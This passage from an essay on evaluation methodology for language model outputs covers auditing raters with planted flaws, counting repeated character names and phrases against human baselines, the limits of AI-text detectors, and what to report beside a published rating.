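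Giving the auditors more time won't by itself make them independent of the raters' taste. The developer could give them the source documents and a plain list of the answer's claims in place of the answer itself. To catch shallow answers, the auditors could write down what a good answer needs to include before they read any. The developer could also plant a few flaws in the audit sample to measure how many faults the auditors miss, but would have to leave those answers out of the calculation above.

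An audit of 100 answers is too small to measure the raters' detection rate well. Here they caught 15 of 30 shallow answers, a rate of 50% with a margin of about 18 points, and separate rates for plain and polished text would be even less precise. Planted flaws are more useful for this because the developer can make as many as they need.

If the cheap ratings come from a model judge, the developer must not train and correct the judge with the same audited answers. The judge will do unusually well on answers it has trained on, so its errors will look smaller than they are. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* warns that this reuse makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

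### Counting across many outputs

Auditors who judge answers one at a time are no better than other raters at detecting sameness across answers. To measure it, the developer has to choose something countable, such as a phrase, a metaphor or a character's name, and compare how often it recurs across many outputs with how often it recurs in human writing.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, counted names in 44,782 stories from 20 models, in English, Spanish, French and German. Their main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name:

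chance of a match = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a particular name, N is the total number of characters, and Σ means the sum over all names. If four of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Elias and the other four have unique names, the chance of a match is (12 + 2)/90, or about 16%.

When the models chose names freely, the average chance of a match was 7.3%. The researchers then banned each model's 20 most common names. Matches between previously common names almost disappeared, but the models began to repeat new ones, and Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times. The overall chance of a match was still about 1.6%, and nearly 90% of that came from the new names. A developer who searched only for the banned names would have thought the problem was almost solved.

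The most successful method had a program reject names that the model had already used too often, which cut matches by 95%. Three people, including one of the researchers, compared 12 pairs of stories written with and without this method, without knowing which was which. They found the names more natural with the method in six of the eight pairs where they reached a majority, which could easily be chance. On creativity, they leaned towards the stories written without it. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out a real preference, but the comparisons didn't reveal the large drop in sameness that counting matches did.

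Counting phrases can also reveal a habit that raters encourage. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) documents a rise in "rather than" contrasts in research papers about language technology. In datasets where people chose between answers, the phrase made an answer more likely to be chosen, and people favoured it more consistently than model judges did.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared characters' names in model-written stories with official registers of real people's names. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register, so the models weren't simply copying real-life name frequencies. But novelists don't choose names the way parents do, and we can't tell from this study how much more repetitive the models are than human writers. That would require human stories of similar length and genre,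 preferably written from the same prompts.

Human text from before language models is the safer baseline, because people may have used models to write or edit newer text. Suppose a phrase appears in 40% of a model's stories and 2% of stories that people wrote alone. If a quarter of the stories in a recent collection labelled as human came from the model, the phrase will appear in 11.5% of the collection. The model will then seem to use the phrase about 3.5 times as often as people do, when the true figure is 20 times.

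Detection software can't be relied on to remove machine-written text from a recent collection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 as its human text. Among its abstracts from 2023 to 2025, a detector called Pangram flagged 2.1% of those in chemistry and 26.6% of those in theology. Theologians may use models more, or the detector may mistake their style for a machine's, and the flags alone don't show which. Paying people to write new stories has a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that models had written most of the submissions to their pilot.

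Fashions in names and phrases change, so some differences from older text will reflect the date and not the author. Models were probably also trained on many of the older texts, which could make their writing more like the baseline.

The baseline can't show which writing is better, either. A program that named every character with a random string of letters would almost never repeat a name, but its stories would be unpleasant to read. When the researchers banned the 20 common names, the models also started inventing names, so the share of characters in the English stories with a name from the official register fell from 52% to 20%. Names repeated less often, but many of the new ones may have suited the stories less well.

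### What to report beside a rating

Readers can't apply any of these checks to a published score if they don't know how the developer obtained it. Elangovan and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 5% of human evaluations to be repeatable. A short table beside the score would help. This one uses the raters from the invented example and supposes that they are nurses judging medical answers:

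| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Who rated | 40 nurses, none of whom work for the developer |
| Time | A median of six minutes per answer |
| Information | The patient's question and current medical guidelines, but not the name of the model |
| Exact question | "Does this answer leave out anything the patient needs to know?" |
| Detection rate | 90 of 100 planted flaws in plain text; 40 of 100 in polished text |
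| False alarms | None in 100 unedited answers |
| Audited result | Raters flagged 15%; corrected to 30%, plus or minus 7 points |

Readers can judge what the raters could have checked from the time and information they had. Six minutes may be enough to confirm a dose with the guidelines at hand, but may not be without them. The detection rates help explain why the audit's figure was twice the raters'. If four in five of the model's shallow answers are polished, these nurses will catch only half of all its shallow answers.

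The data should allow other people to repeat the analysis. Besides the repeated items mentioned earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including some items that differ only in wording, presenting items in random order and providing information about the raters. Researchers can use the reworded items to check whether the same person's answer changes with the wording.

Developers should also give a date and model version with any detection rate, because the next version's flaws may be harder to spot. If they haven't measured the rate, they should say so beside the score, so that nobody mistakes the 15% of answers that raters flagged for the share that were shallow.
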